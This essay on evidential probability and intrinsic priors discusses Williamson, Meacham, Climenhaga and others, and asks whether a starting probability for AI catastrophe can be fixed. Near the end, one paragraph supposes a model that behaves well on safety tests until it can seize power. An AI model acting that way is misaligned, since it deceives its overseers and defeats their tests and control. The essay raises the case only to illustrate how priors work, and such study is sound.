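# The intrinsic prior of evidential probability and whether it can give AI catastrophe a starting probability

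## Priors, evidential probability and what is being asked about AI catastrophe

The evidential probability of a hypothesis is how probable it is on a given body of evidence. It differs from a *credence*, which is a person's actual degree of belief as a number from 0 to 1, since people can be much more confident than their evidence warrants. To work out an evidential probability, one starts with a probability function from before the evidence came in and adjusts it. The philosopher Timothy Williamson takes this starting function to reflect how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation, and a starting function of that kind is an *intrinsic prior*. Philosophers of science and of religion have argued for decades about whether intrinsic priors exist and how anyone could find out their values. The argument now matters in practice because people assign widely different probabilities to the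 hypothesis that artificial intelligence will bring about a catastrophe for humanity, and some of the difference may come from the priors they start from.

### Conditional probability and Bayes' theorem

The probability of a hypothesis H conditional on evidence E, written P(H | E), is P(H and E) divided by P(E), if P(E) is greater than zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American deaths in 2000. Of about 275 million Americans alive on 1 January, 2.4 million died during the year, so a randomly chosen American had a probability of 0.0087 of dying. About 16.6 million were 75 or older, and 1.36 million of these died, so the probability of dying conditional on being 75 or older was 1.36/16.6, or 0.082. The reverse conditional probability, that of being 75 or older given that one died, was much higher, at 0.57.

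The *prior* is the probability of the hypothesis before taking the evidence into account, here 0.0087. The *posterior* is its probability afterwards, here 0.082. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, here 57%. This last term can confuse newcomers, because in ordinary English "the likelihood of H" means how likely H is.

Bayes' theorem connects the three, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of H are P(H) divided by P(not-H), so a probability of 1/4 is odds of 1 to 3. In this form the theorem reads:

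P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. About 57% of the Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, compared with about 5.6% of those who survived the year. Being 75 or older therefore has a Bayes factor of 0.57/0.056, or about 10, in favor of having died that year. The prior odds of death were roughly 1 to 114. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of about 1 to 11, or a probability of about 0.08, which agrees with the 0.082 from direct counting.

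The arithmetic so far doesn't determine how anyone should change their beliefs. That takes a further principle, *conditionalization*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* says roughly that if someone becomes certain of E, and E is everything new that they have learned, then their new probability for H should be their old probability for H conditional on E. The posterior from one update then serves as the prior for the next, so a prior can already reflect a lot of evidence. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a prior of 1 in 100, for example, has usually drawn on what they know about history and technology. Removing all such evidence would leave a distribution that reflects none, and it is hard to say what that distribution looks like.

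### Why the starting value matters

Suppose some body of evidence is ten times more probable if AI catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Four people agree on this and differ only in their priors.

| Prior probability | Prior odds | Odds after a Bayes factor of 10 | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | about 91% |
| 1/64 | 1 to 63 | 10 to 63 | about 14% |
| 1/100 | 1 to 99 | 10 to 99 | about 9% |
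| 1/10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | 10 to 9,999 | about 0.1% |

A person at 91% and a person at 0.1% will probably want very different laws, even though they have the same evidence. When the prior is small, the posterior is roughly the prior times the Bayes factor, so a hundredfold difference in priors produces a nearly hundredfold difference in posteriors. A factor of 10 is not weak by ordinary standards. Learning that someone is over 75 supports the hypothesis that they will die within the year by about that much. Reaching even odds takes a factor of 63 from a prior of 1/64 and 9,999 from a prior of 1/10,000.

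The example is simpler than a real dispute because it stipulates the Bayes factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayes' theorem gives three circumstances in which people with different priors can still agree on a likelihood: the hypothesis assigns the evidence an objective chance, there are known frequencies, or the hypothesis logically entails the evidence. A medical test has known frequencies, since doctors can count how often it comes up positive in sick and in healthy patients. The hypothesis of AI catastrophe fits none of these circumstances well. For example, nobody has counted how often reports of an AI model misleading its testers turn up in worlds that are heading for catastrophe and in worlds that are not, and the hypothesis does not entail such a report. People in a real dispute could therefore disagree about the Bayes factor as well as the prior. Even if they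 agreed on the Bayes factor, the spread in the table would remain.

The usual way to define a person's credence is by the bets they would accept, but this does not help much either. On this approach, someone with a credence of 0.1 in a hypothesis will pay up to ten cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the hypothesis is true. But it would be irrational to buy a ticket on all human life ending within ten years, whatever one's credence in it, because nobody would be left to collect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayesian epistemology, dissatisfaction with the betting interpretation was one of the main reasons Richard Jeffrey developed a different foundation for decision theory.

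### What "AI catastrophe" may mean

The claim "there will be an AI catastrophe" is too vague to have a definite prior probability, because people use "AI catastrophe" for at least three kinds of outcome: mass death, human extinction, and a permanent loss of human control over the future.

The mass-death sense is the loosest. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects around 10% of the world's population and humanity can eventually recover, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Their historical examples include the Black Death, but their AI examples include mass unemployment and cyberattacks on a country's financial system, so "affects" covers much more than deaths. Someone who means mass death therefore has to say how many deaths.

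Even the probability of extinction depends on what has to die out. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects the answer that it is the human species, because our species will die out eventually in any case, and its slow evolution into another species need not be catastrophic. She suggests that the best extinction-based definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the strict biological sense, in which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. If flourishing sentient machines replaced every human being, that would be extinction in the biological sense but not under Greaves's definition. Two forecasters who expect the same future could therefore report different probabilities of "extinction".

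Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilization's long-term direction, along with every realistic means of regaining it. This requires no deaths, and people might remain numerous and prosperous throughout. Handing decisions to machines does not count as permanent disempowerment so long as people can still take the decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki list irreversible collapse as a separate endpoint, in which humans survive but permanently lose the capacity for a viable civilization.

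How much the choice of event can move a number is clear from their accounting. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, let E be the occurrence of any of the permanent endpoints, and let Q be the probability of avoiding all of those endpoints if C happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

where the last term covers outcomes such as a gradual loss of control with no disaster along the way. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers in, so here are some invented ones. If P(C) is 10%, Q is 80%, and the probability of a permanent endpoint without a disaster is 3%, then P(E) is 2% plus 3%, or 5%. The same person could truthfully report 10%, 2% or 5% as the risk of AI catastrophe, depending on whether the listener had in mind a disaster, a permanent loss by way of a disaster, or a permanent loss by any route.

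Defining catastrophe by how bad it is might avoid this sorting of outcomes, and Greaves explores that approach in detail. Roughly, the version she leans towards counts an event as an existential catastrophe if supposing that it happens lowers the expected value of the future by a large fraction of the amount that immediate, painless extinction would. (Expected value is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities.) She says the "large fraction" might be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. The probabilities in the calculation are the evaluator's evidential probabilities, which is awkward for anyone looking for a prior, because the definition of catastrophe already depends on them.

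Suppose the expected value of the future is 100, and would be 0 if humanity went extinct. A dictatorship equipped with advanced AI then takes over the world, and the future is worth 0 if the regime lasts and 100 if people overthrow it. With a 1% chance of overthrow, the expected value drops by 99, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe at both the 50% and 90% thresholds. With a 30% chance, it drops by 70, which meets only the 50% threshold. So people whose priors lead them to different views about how long such regimes last can disagree about whether the takeover *is* an existential catastrophe, even before they consider how probable it is. That does not make the definition a bad one, though Greaves says her arguments for it are not watertight. But it is easier to assign a starting probability to a descriptive hypothesis, namely that AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers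 humanity. This hypothesis leaves out some terrible outcomes, and a forecaster who has those in mind should say so next to the number.

The number also needs a date. A constant risk of 0.1% a year from the end of 2026 would come to about 2.4% by the end of 2050, 7% by the end of 2100 and 63% over a thousand years, so two people who quote 2.4% and 63% may agree about the risk. Permanence complicates the matter, because nobody alive in 2100 could be certain that a loss of control in that year was permanent. Greaves makes this point about an observer speaking shortly after a totalitarian takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend that assessors who measure failure to recover by some date report it as that, rather than as irreversible loss.

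Their general requirement is that anyone who gives a probability of catastrophe should define the event, the AI's deployment setting and the period, and state the evidence and assumptions behind the figure. That seems right, and it is a modest demand. "By the end of 2100, AI will have caused the death of every living human being" specifies the event and the date, which is part of what they require. No one can judge whether a bare "10% chance of catastrophe" is too high or too low, because it specifies neither.

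### Three tests for a proposed prior

Once the event and the date are fixed, several procedures can still produce a starting probability, and their defenders define success quite differently. Three questions are worth asking about each procedure.

*Does the procedure yield a value, or at least a bound?* A bound can be useful because if someone can show that the prior is at most 1/1,000, a Bayes factor of 10 cannot raise the posterior above 1%. A range from 1/10,000 to 1/2 is much less useful, since the same evidence leaves a posterior anywhere from 0.1% to 91%. An answer of "low" gives no number to combine with the Bayes factor.

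One test of a starting probability is whether it stays the same when the problem is described in a different but equally good way. If we divide the future into "AI catastrophe" and "no AI catastrophe" and treat the two as equally likely, the probability of catastrophe is 1/2. It rises to 2/3 if we instead treat extinction, survival under permanent disempowerment, and neither as three equally likely outcomes, although nothing about AI has changed. A defender of one of these values can reply, perhaps rightly, that one description is better than the other, but must then explain why, and that explanation determines the number.

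Subjective Bayesians accept nearly any coherent prior, meaning one that obeys the laws of probability. The standard complaint, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayesian epistemology sets out, is that inferences in science would then be no more rational than inferences in astrology, because both can be reconstructed as reasoning from some coherent prior. A person who claims that 1/100 is the correct prior, and that 1/10,000 is a mistake, is claiming more than coherence and should be able to offer a reason to someone who holds 1/10,000. The reason need not persuade the doubter, but it has to be more than a report that 1/100 feels about right.

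A prior could fail this last test and still be correct if, as Greaves describes it, there is a fact of the matter about what evidential probabilities are, even though limited creatures like us may find it difficult to work out. But nobody else would have grounds for adopting an unsupported prior, and a number that only its author has grounds to use is of little help in a public disagreement about AI.

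### Two Williamsons and two theories

Two philosophers named Williamson write about probability and evidence, and they are easy to confuse. Timothy Williamson, who wrote *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000, according to the University of Oxford's *Timothy Williamson* page), holds that a person's evidence is what that person knows, and he obtains evidential probabilities by conditioning on that knowledge. Jon Williamson, of the University of Manchester, is an objective Bayesian. He holds that evidence and general norms fix, or nearly fix, which credences are rational, and he selects them by maximum entropy, a rule for choosing the least committal distribution that fits the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites a "Williamson" who does not accept conditionalization in any form. In context this appears to be Jon, and a reader who took it to be Timothy would get Timothy's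 view backwards.

The phrase "evidential probability" can also cause confusion because it is the name of a theory that Henry Kyburg developed. In *Evidential Probability*, Kyburg and Teng (2001) say that probabilities should reflect empirical frequencies in the world, and that the probability of a specific event should depend on everything we know about that event. Kyburg's theory starts from statistics about similar cases, whereas Timothy Williamson starts from the plausibility of hypotheses before any investigation. Kyburg's approach can use death rates for the American chosen at random in 2000, but there is no record of past cases to count for human extinction by AI. In *Evidential Probability and Objective Bayesian Epistemology*, by Williamson and Wheeler, the phrase refers to Kyburg's theory, and the Williamson is Jon, not Timothy.

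## What Timothy Williamson's initial distribution is and what it settles

In *Knowledge and its Limits*, Timothy Williamson ("Williamson" from here on) calls his initial distribution P. P measures "something like the intrinsic plausibility of hypotheses prior to investigation". The probability of a hypothesis h for a person is then P(h | e), where e is everything the person knows. Williamson's earlier paper "Conditionalizing on Knowledge" (1998) takes the same approach.

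Williamson says much less about his initial distribution, P, than about knowledge. P obeys the standard axioms of probability and has a value for every proposition, including those nobody has thought of. But he doesn't say which features make a hypothesis intrinsically plausible, unlike the philosopher of religion Richard Swinburne, who appeals to simplicity and scope. So anyone who hopes to get a starting probability for AI catastrophe from P has to ask how much we can know about P without a definition.

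### What P does in the theory

P stays the same when a person gains or loses evidence. Suppose a woman sees a fair coin land heads. She knows that it landed heads, so the probability of heads on her evidence is 1. If she later forgets the result, the probability is 1/2 again. Ordinary conditionalization cannot produce this change, because a proposition that has reached probability 1 keeps it through every later update. Williamson gets the right answer by conditioning P on whatever she knows at each moment.

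Nobody can know a falsehood, so on this theory falsehoods are never evidence. Williamson's *The Content of Legal Evidence* (2025) gives the example of a witness who provides a false alibi. The court's evidence is that she gave that testimony, and it does not include what she said. Similarly, if an AI company published a fabricated safety result, the only evidence its believing readers would gain is that the company published it.

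P also helps to measure how strongly a known fact supports a hypothesis. This is otherwise hard to do, because a known fact has probability 1 and conditioning on it again changes nothing. Williamson imagines ten tosses of a coin and the hypothesis that it landed the same way every time, which has an initial probability of 1/512. Witness A claims to have seen the first six tosses land heads. Witness B then reports that the last four landed tails, and A admits to lying. If B is truthful, the hypothesis now requires only that the first six tosses also landed tails, so its probability is about 1/64, eight times its initial value. But just before B spoke, we still trusted A, and the hypothesis had a probability of 1/16. Compared with that value, B's report would look like evidence against the hypothesis, but only because A had misled us. In the same way, a value of P for AI catastrophe would let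 us work out how strongly everything learned about AI so far supports that hypothesis.

### Why P is nobody's credence

Williamson argues that evidential probabilities can't be the credences of a perfectly rational being with the same evidence, because there are no such credences. The idea that they are is a natural one, since people's actual credences can stray from their evidence. Eder reconstructs Williamson's argument premise by premise in *Evidential Probabilities and Credences*, and it runs roughly as follows.

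Let a be a logical truth so obscure that nobody is confident of it. We can't be sure of any example, but one candidate is the claim that Goldbach's conjecture (every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes) follows from the standard axioms of arithmetic. Let b be the hypothesis that no one has great credence in a.

1. Our evidence makes b very probable, say 95%.
2. Suppose that evidential probabilities are the credences of an ideal agent with our evidence. Then this agent has a credence of 95% in b.
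3. Because a is a logical truth, b is logically equivalent to "a and b". An ideal agent has equal credence in equivalent propositions, and so has a credence of 95% in "a and b".
4. But "a and b" means that a is true and no one has great credence in it. Anyone who is 95% confident of this is at least 95% confident of a, which makes the second half false. An ideal agent would be aware of that, and so would not have a high credence in "a and b".

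The conjunction resembles G. E. Moore's example "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which may well be true but which nobody can sensibly believe. Since steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, Williamson concludes that no ideal agent could have exactly our evidence. An ideal agent would be confident of a and would know that it was, whereas we don't know this about ourselves.

It follows that there is no credence a perfectly rational being with our evidence would have in AI catastrophe, or anything else. Williamson also concludes that betting arguments cannot establish what evidential probabilities are like, because at best they show how an ideal agent's credences must behave. And P is not an ur-prior if we define an ur-prior as what a rational person's credences should match.

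### Eder's replies

Eder aims to show that Bayesians can keep a close tie between evidential probability and rational credence, and she offers several ways to do it, each with drawbacks. She does not try to refute Williamson's account of P.

One way is to ask whom "no one" covers. If it means "no human being", step 1 is plausible but step 4 fails, since an ideal agent can consistently believe that a is true and that no human being is confident of it. If it covers ideal agents as well, step 4 is plausible but Eder doubts step 1. Ideal agents are by definition confident of every logical truth, so perhaps no evidence could make it probable that none of them is confident of a. This last point seems weak because it depends on the assumption, which Eder acknowledges, that ideal agents exist, perhaps in some abstract way, and our evidence suggests that there are none. So b can be very probable even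 when "no one" covers ideal agents, and Williamson's argument works.

Bayesians could also weaken the ideal agent, keeping it perfect at logic and mathematics but limiting its insight into its own mind. Such an agent might well be confident of "a and b", and step 4 would then fail. Eder regards this as tenable because ideal agents are our own constructions. The drawback is that rationality would then cover only logic and mathematics.

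She prefers to speak of the credences that people *ought* to have instead of ideal agents. On this reading, the probability of h on some evidence is r if and only if it ought to be the case that anyone with exactly that evidence has a credence of r in h. "Ought" here describes how things would ideally be, whether or not humans are capable of it. Williamson's steps then imply that nobody ought to have our evidence as their total evidence. This is less strange than it sounds, because we would be better off if we were confident of a and knew that we were.

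But this conclusion causes a technical problem. If nobody has our evidence in any ideal situation, then "anyone with our evidence has a credence of 0.1 in h" is true in every ideal situation, simply because it applies to no one there. The same is true for a credence of 0.9, so the probability of h on our evidence would be both 0.1 and 0.9. To avoid this, Eder restricts the definition to evidence that there is nothing wrong with having. She admits that this leaves it unclear how to treat other evidence. This is a serious problem for a forecaster, because there is something wrong with having our actual evidence. The restricted definition therefore gives no probability on our evidence for AI catastrophe or for rain tomorrow.

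A Bayesian can avoid the restriction by denying step 1, but must then hold that our evidence does not make it probable that nobody believes some very obscure theorem. Eder's remaining proposal is that people ought not to have a credence that differs from the evidential probability, though they may have no credence at all. This no longer explains what evidential probability is, but it does allow someone to decline to form a credence in AI catastrophe without breaking any rule, even if there is a correct number.

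I see no way to get a value of P from any of these replies. If someone asks what starting probability to use, the answer "the credence you ought to have" doesn't give them a number.

### Whether P is empty

The obvious complaint about P is that it has no content. Williamson gives neither a definition of P nor a procedure for computing it, so a critic may suspect that P is just whatever distribution gives the right evidential probabilities.

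Williamson replies that demanding definitions can do a lot of damage. Set theory would not exist if mathematicians had needed a precise definition of "set" before they could start. He says it is sometimes best to "theorize with a vague but powerful notion" and let the theory make it more precise. He also compares probability with possibility, which is vague too and which we cannot define by the form of sentences. Yet we can hardly do without possibility, and we know some exact rules for it. For example, "A or B" is possible if and only if A is possible or B is possible.

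Williamson adds that other Bayesians are no better off. They can define credences quite precisely by betting behavior, but this doesn't tell them what the evidence supports, because almost any conclusion follows from a sufficiently eccentric prior. For example, someone who starts at about 1 in 99,000 will end up at only 1% after evidence with a Bayes factor of 1,000. So when Bayesians tackle a particular problem, they assume that priors are "reasonable", and he says we judge a prior reasonable when it fits our intuitions about intrinsic plausibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* partly supports him, since it names prior plausibility assessments and likelihoods as the two basic components of Bayesian inference about hypotheses.

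Williamson's more recent work adds little about P itself. In *E = K, but what about R?*, he maintains that the way to defeat a theory of evidence is to produce a better one, but he sets aside which probability distribution is relevant. His 2025 paper on legal evidence defines the probability of a hypothesis on evidence using a measure that only has to satisfy the probability axioms. Others also defend the general approach, including Eagle (2023), who in *Probability and Inductive Logic* represents the overall support for a hypothesis by its probability on the total evidence.

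This is a good defense of using P in a theory. Williamson obtains results with it, and many of them depend little on its exact values. One example can be adapted from his abstract grid of possibilities to a town laid out as a grid. A woman is at a crossing in the town and can tell where she is only to within one block. For all she knows, she is at the crossing where she really is (the center) or at any of its four neighbors. If these five crossings have equal weight, the hypothesis that she is at one of the center's four neighbors is 80% probable on her evidence, although it is false. At any of those neighbors, her evidence would be different and the hypothesis would be only 20% probable. So there is only a 20% probability, on her evidence, that the hypothesis is 80% probable. People can therefore be badly placed to know what their own evidence supports. Williamson (2014) uses similar models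 to argue that someone can know a thing even though it is improbable, on their evidence, that they know it.

The equal weights in the town example are stipulated, but nobody can stipulate a probability for AI catastrophe and expect others to accept it. The comparison with set theory helps Williamson less here, because the axioms of set theory settle many questions about which sets there are, while the axioms of probability allow any number from 0 to 1 for AI catastrophe, so long as its negation gets the rest. In models with finitely many possibilities, Williamson thinks it natural to require also that P give each possibility a probability greater than 0. Catastrophe then has a probability greater than 0, as most people already accepted.

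Williamson also allows what counts as intrinsically plausible to vary with context. This is harmless in an abstract theory. But if one person starts with a probability of 1/100 for AI catastrophe and another with 1/10,000, both may be right in their own contexts, in which case neither has given the other any reason to change.

### Green and grue

P does have content in some cases, and the clearest is Nelson Goodman's example of "green" and "grue". Earlier writers had hoped that logic could supply the probabilities. Peden (2021) explains in *Probability and arguments* that John Maynard Keynes took probabilities to be relations between a hypothesis and some evidence, like the relations of deductive logic. Rudolf Carnap later tried to compute them from the form of sentences. Williamson calls Carnap's program moribund on the grounds that the difference between "green" and "grue" is not formal.

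An object is *grue* at a time if the time is before 1 January 2030 and the object is green, or the time is on or after that date and the object is blue. Every green emerald anyone has examined so far was also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit our observations equally well, but the second implies that emeralds will be blue in 2030.

For example, suppose the evidence is that every emerald examined so far was green when examined. The green and grue hypotheses both entail this, so its probability is 1 given either of them. Suppose also that the only other hypothesis is that emeralds come in various colors, and that the probability of the evidence given it is 1/1,000. The table compares a prior that gives green and grue equal probability with one that favors green by 1,000 to 1.

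| Hypothesis | Equal prior | Posterior | Prior favoring green | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | 10% | 49.8% | 10% | 99.0% |
| All emeralds are grue | 10% | 49.8% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Emeralds come in various colors | 80% | 0.4% | 89.99% | 0.9% |

With the equal prior, the probability that emeralds will be green in 2030 is close to 1/2. Observing another million green emeralds would not change the ratio between the probabilities of green and grue, because the Bayes factor between them is 1 until that date.

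Adding more rivals makes the problem worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* considers a series in which the change to blue comes on the first day after 1 January 2030, on the second day, and so on. If form determined the prior, each of these hypotheses would have the same prior as "all emeralds are green", because they all share its form. Since there are infinitely many of them, that prior would have to approach 0. Even with only 3,650 such rivals, the green hypothesis could have a prior of at most 1 in 3,651, and observations before 2030 could not raise its probability above theirs.

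P must therefore give green much more weight than grue. We can put a lower bound on how much by working backwards from a posterior that nearly everyone accepts. Suppose that someone who knows only the colors observed so far should be at least 99% confident that emeralds will still be green in ten years. Then P must give green at least 99 times the combined weight of all the rivals on which the color changes within those ten years.

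Everything we have observed about minerals fits the hypothesis that they keep their colors until 2030 and then change, so some preference against that hypothesis has to come before the observations. This is why P matters to our dismissal of grue, even if we say we dismiss it because we have learned that minerals don't suddenly change color.

P also remains the same under redescription, which was one of the tests for a proposed prior. Goodman pointed out that someone could start with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before 2030 and green afterwards) as basic words. To them, our word "green" changes its meaning with the date, because it applies to things that are grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards. A prior based on the form of sentences changes with the vocabulary, but P stays the same because it attaches to propositions, and the two vocabularies express the same ones. This doesn't help much if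 we have no independent way to find P's value.

### Skeptical hypotheses

Hypotheses about deceiving demons raise a similar problem. Suppose a man seems to see a bloody knife. There may be one, or there may be none and a demon is producing the experience. Both hypotheses predict the experience, so if it were his only evidence, only P could make the ordinary hypothesis more probable than the demon one.

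For Williamson, however, the man usually has more evidence than this. He ordinarily sees, and so knows, that there is blood on the knife. That knowledge is part of his evidence and rules out the demon hypothesis whatever P is. If a demon really is deceiving him, he lacks that knowledge, and Williamson accepts that his evidence may then give his belief no support. Williamson suggests that the belief seems reasonable because the man is using good habits of judgment in very unlucky circumstances. P therefore matters less to rejecting the demon hypothesis than one might expect. The same would be true of grue for anyone who already knows that all emeralds are green.

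Sgaravatti gives the prior a larger role in *Scepticism, defeasible evidence and entitlement*, arguing that in some skeptical cases a belief has no support from the person's total evidence and is justified solely by its prior probability under P. He regards this as a kind of entitlement, meaning a right to believe something without evidence for it.

### How far such judgments reach

If somebody *knew* that AI would not cause a catastrophe by 2100, the probability of one on their evidence would be 0, whatever P was. It is hard to see how anybody could know this now. So P matters, and the question is whether we can work out its value from judgments like the one about grue.

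With the emeralds, we could work backwards from a posterior that nearly everyone accepts. We can't do that for AI catastrophe, because people disagree about the posterior. Neither the hypothesis of catastrophe nor its negation is contrived in the way that "all emeralds are grue" is. Even if catastrophe is intrinsically less plausible than its absence because it is the more specific claim, that judgment is consistent with a prior of 1/3 and with a prior of 1/10,000. People who start from those two priors will stay far apart even if they agree about the evidence.

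Intrinsic plausibility is more useful against some narrower hypotheses about AI. Suppose a model has passed every safety test so far. It might always behave well, or it might behave well until 1 January 2030 and do harm from then on. The second hypothesis is about as contrived as grue, and we can dismiss it just as confidently. But the hypothesis that the model will behave well until it is in a position to seize power fits the test results equally well, and there is a reason why its behavior would change at that point. Leaving other possibilities aside, someone who finds permanent good behavior 1,000 times more plausible will give this hypothesis about 0.1%, while someone who finds it 3 times more plausible will give it 25%. Yet both rank the two hypotheses in the same order. They might come closer to agreeing by looking at how training shapes a model's goals, or at how people behave when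 they think nobody is watching, but then they would be relying on evidence rather than intrinsic plausibility.

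## Choosing which starting distribution is meant and what it sets aside

A forecaster who says "my prior for AI catastrophe is 1%" might mean how confident she was when she first thought about it, how confident anyone ought to be before looking at particular evidence, or how strongly certain background facts support the hypothesis, regardless of what anyone believes. These claims have different truth conditions. She also needs to say which facts the 1% is already based on, because otherwise two people can argue about "the prior" while talking about different numbers.

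The same ambiguity comes up in technical work. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model a designer who deploys an AI agent while unsure how the world works and how to specify what she wants. They treat the prior as the designer's uncertainty, whereas such models commonly treat it as the agent's initial uncertainty. Some of the designer's uncertainty comes only from not having had time to spell out her own preferences.

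### What an ur-prior might be

Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, compares several accounts of the starting function. They share a rule, ur-prior conditionalization:

cr(H) = up(H | E)

Here cr(H) is a person's credence in H now, E is all the evidence she has now, and up is her ur-prior. This rule starts from the ur-prior every time, whereas ordinary conditionalization updates her previous credences.

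The difference matters when people make mistakes. Suppose a woman's ur-prior puts the odds of AI catastrophe at 1 to 99. She learns a fact with a Bayes factor of 10 but carelessly multiplies by 100, getting 100 to 99, or about 50%. She then learns a second fact, with a further Bayes factor of 2. If she updates her latest credence, she gets 200 to 99, or 67%, which still includes the mistake. If she conditions her ur-prior on both facts, she gets 20 to 99, or 17%.

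The formula leaves open what up is. It might be the person's *initial credences*, the ones she started with. A value of 1/100 is then correct if she started with it, and someone else may start with a different value. But hardly anyone starts life with a credence in AI catastrophe, and this reading works badly for ideas that people first encounter later. Meacham imagines someone who divides all her confidence between two theories, 0.4 and 0.6, and then hears of a plausible third. Her initial credence in the third theory was zero, so it must stay zero. A person who grew up thinking that only war or disease could end civilization would have the same problem when she first heard about AI.

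On the *functional* reading, up is any function that yields her credences at every time when conditioned on her evidence at that time. A value is correct if such a function assigns it. Other people's credences may fit quite different functions, and even one person's may fit many. If she has known some fact all her life, functions that give it a probability of 0.1 and of 0.9 can fit equally well, and there may be no answer to whether the fact supports a given hypothesis. After a mistake like the one above, there may be no function that fits her whole history, and then nothing she does now can satisfy the rule.

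Meacham prefers to treat the function up as the person's current *evidential standards*, which are roughly what she finds plausible apart from any evidence, or what she thinks she should believe given each possible body of evidence. A value of 1/100 is correct if it reports her standards accurately. Her standards can differ from her neighbor's, and they can change without new evidence, for example if she comes to care less about simplicity.

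Philosophers also describe an ur-prior as the credences someone should have with no evidence. Meacham takes this to follow from all three readings, because the formula returns the ur-prior itself when there is no evidence to condition on.

Each reading also has a stricter version, on which up must satisfy any further norms of rationality. If a woman's evidential standards violate those norms, she must use the rational function closest to her standards. Meacham finds this version the most promising, but says it is incomplete without a way to measure closeness, which depends on what the norms are. Until someone supplies those details, a forecaster cannot use the strict version to determine whether 1/100 is acceptable.

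### Probability as a relation between propositions

On Keynes's view, probability is a relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, and it doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. Franklin (2001) defends this view in *Resurrecting Logical Probability*. In one of his examples, the probability that Tex is rich, given only that Tex is a Texan and that 90% of Texans are rich, is 0.9. A person who answers 0.2 on that evidence has made a mistake.

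Frank Ramsey objected that he could not perceive any such relations, and he suspected that other people could not either, since they agree so little about them. For instance, nobody can say how probable "this is red" makes "that is red". Franklin replies that people agree in plenty of cases, and that few would deny that "the vast majority of trains arrive at their destination" supports "this train will arrive". The red example has no precise answer because the evidence has so little *weight*, Keynes's term for the amount of evidence behind a probability. If we know only that a coin looks symmetrical, its probability of landing heads is 1/2. If we also know that it landed heads in about 500 of 1,000 tosses, the probability is still 1/2 but has much more weight.

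Franklin also accepts that some probabilities don't exist, such as the probability that the moon is made of green cheese given that the CIA murdered Marilyn Monroe. This seems a fair answer to Ramsey, but it doesn't help much with AI catastrophe, because in Franklin's clearest cases the evidence includes a proportion, and nobody knows what proportion of civilizations AI destroys.

Climenhaga (2023), in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*, also takes probabilities to be relations that hold regardless of what anyone believes, and counts Timothy Williamson among those with a similar view. On his view, a value is correct if the evidence supports the hypothesis to that degree. He leaves open whether these *degrees of support* are always precise and whether we can know them without investigating the world.

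One of his arguments concerns a man called Ernest. Before Ernest was born, someone tossed a coin to choose between two urns, one with two white balls and one black, the other with one white and two black. As a newborn, Ernest was put into the chosen urn and came out holding a white ball. The ball's colour was the first thing he ever learned, and he had no credences until afterwards. Years later he hears about the coin and the urns. The odds that he was in the mostly white urn are (1/2 × 2/3) to (1/2 × 1/3), or 2 to 1, so the probability is 2/3.

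This calculation is clearly right, but it uses a probability of 2/3 for drawing white from the mostly white urn. Ernest has been certain that he drew white for as long as he has had credences, so 2/3 cannot be the initial credence he had or should have had. Climenhaga concludes that it is a degree of support. He adds that evidential standards avoid the problem only if they are something like a person's beliefs about degrees of support.

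If he is right, a prior for AI catastrophe need not be an opinion that anyone ever held. A forecaster can ask how strongly part of her knowledge, taken alone, supports the hypothesis, even if she has always known the rest.

### Whether rational people may differ

*Uniqueness* is the thesis that a body of evidence makes exactly one set of credences rational, and *permissivism* is its denial. Climenhaga points out that believing in degrees of support doesn't commit anyone to either view. Suppose that two functions measure support, and that on today's evidence one gives AI catastrophe a probability of 1% and the other 10%. A very permissive rule would let a person use either and switch at will. A stricter rule would require her to keep using the one she chose, and a still stricter rule would assign her one, though it might assign someone else the other. If there is only one function, everyone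 with the same evidence should give catastrophe the same probability.

Greco and Hedden (2016), in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, defend uniqueness by asking what we use the word "rational" for. They argue that we use it to decide whose opinions to defer to and to plan what to believe in various situations, and that permissivism conflicts with both uses. Suppose two analysts have the same evidence about AI, and one reports 1% and the other 30%. If both are rational, a politician can't use their rationality to decide which one to follow. A permissivist could reply that the politician should follow the analyst whose standards she shares, but then she needs to know the analysts' standards as well as whether they are rational.

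Permissivists need only one counterexample to uniqueness. *New argument for uniqueness about evidential support* gives one from Rosen, in which two jurors hear the same evidence and disagree about the defendant's guilt, though neither is irrational. Meacham describes a case closer to the dispute about priors. One theory is simpler, another unifies more phenomena, and the available evidence doesn't distinguish between them. It seems reasonable people could weigh simplicity and unification differently, and so disagree about which theory is more plausible. Defenders of uniqueness have to say that one weighting is correct, even if nobody knows which.

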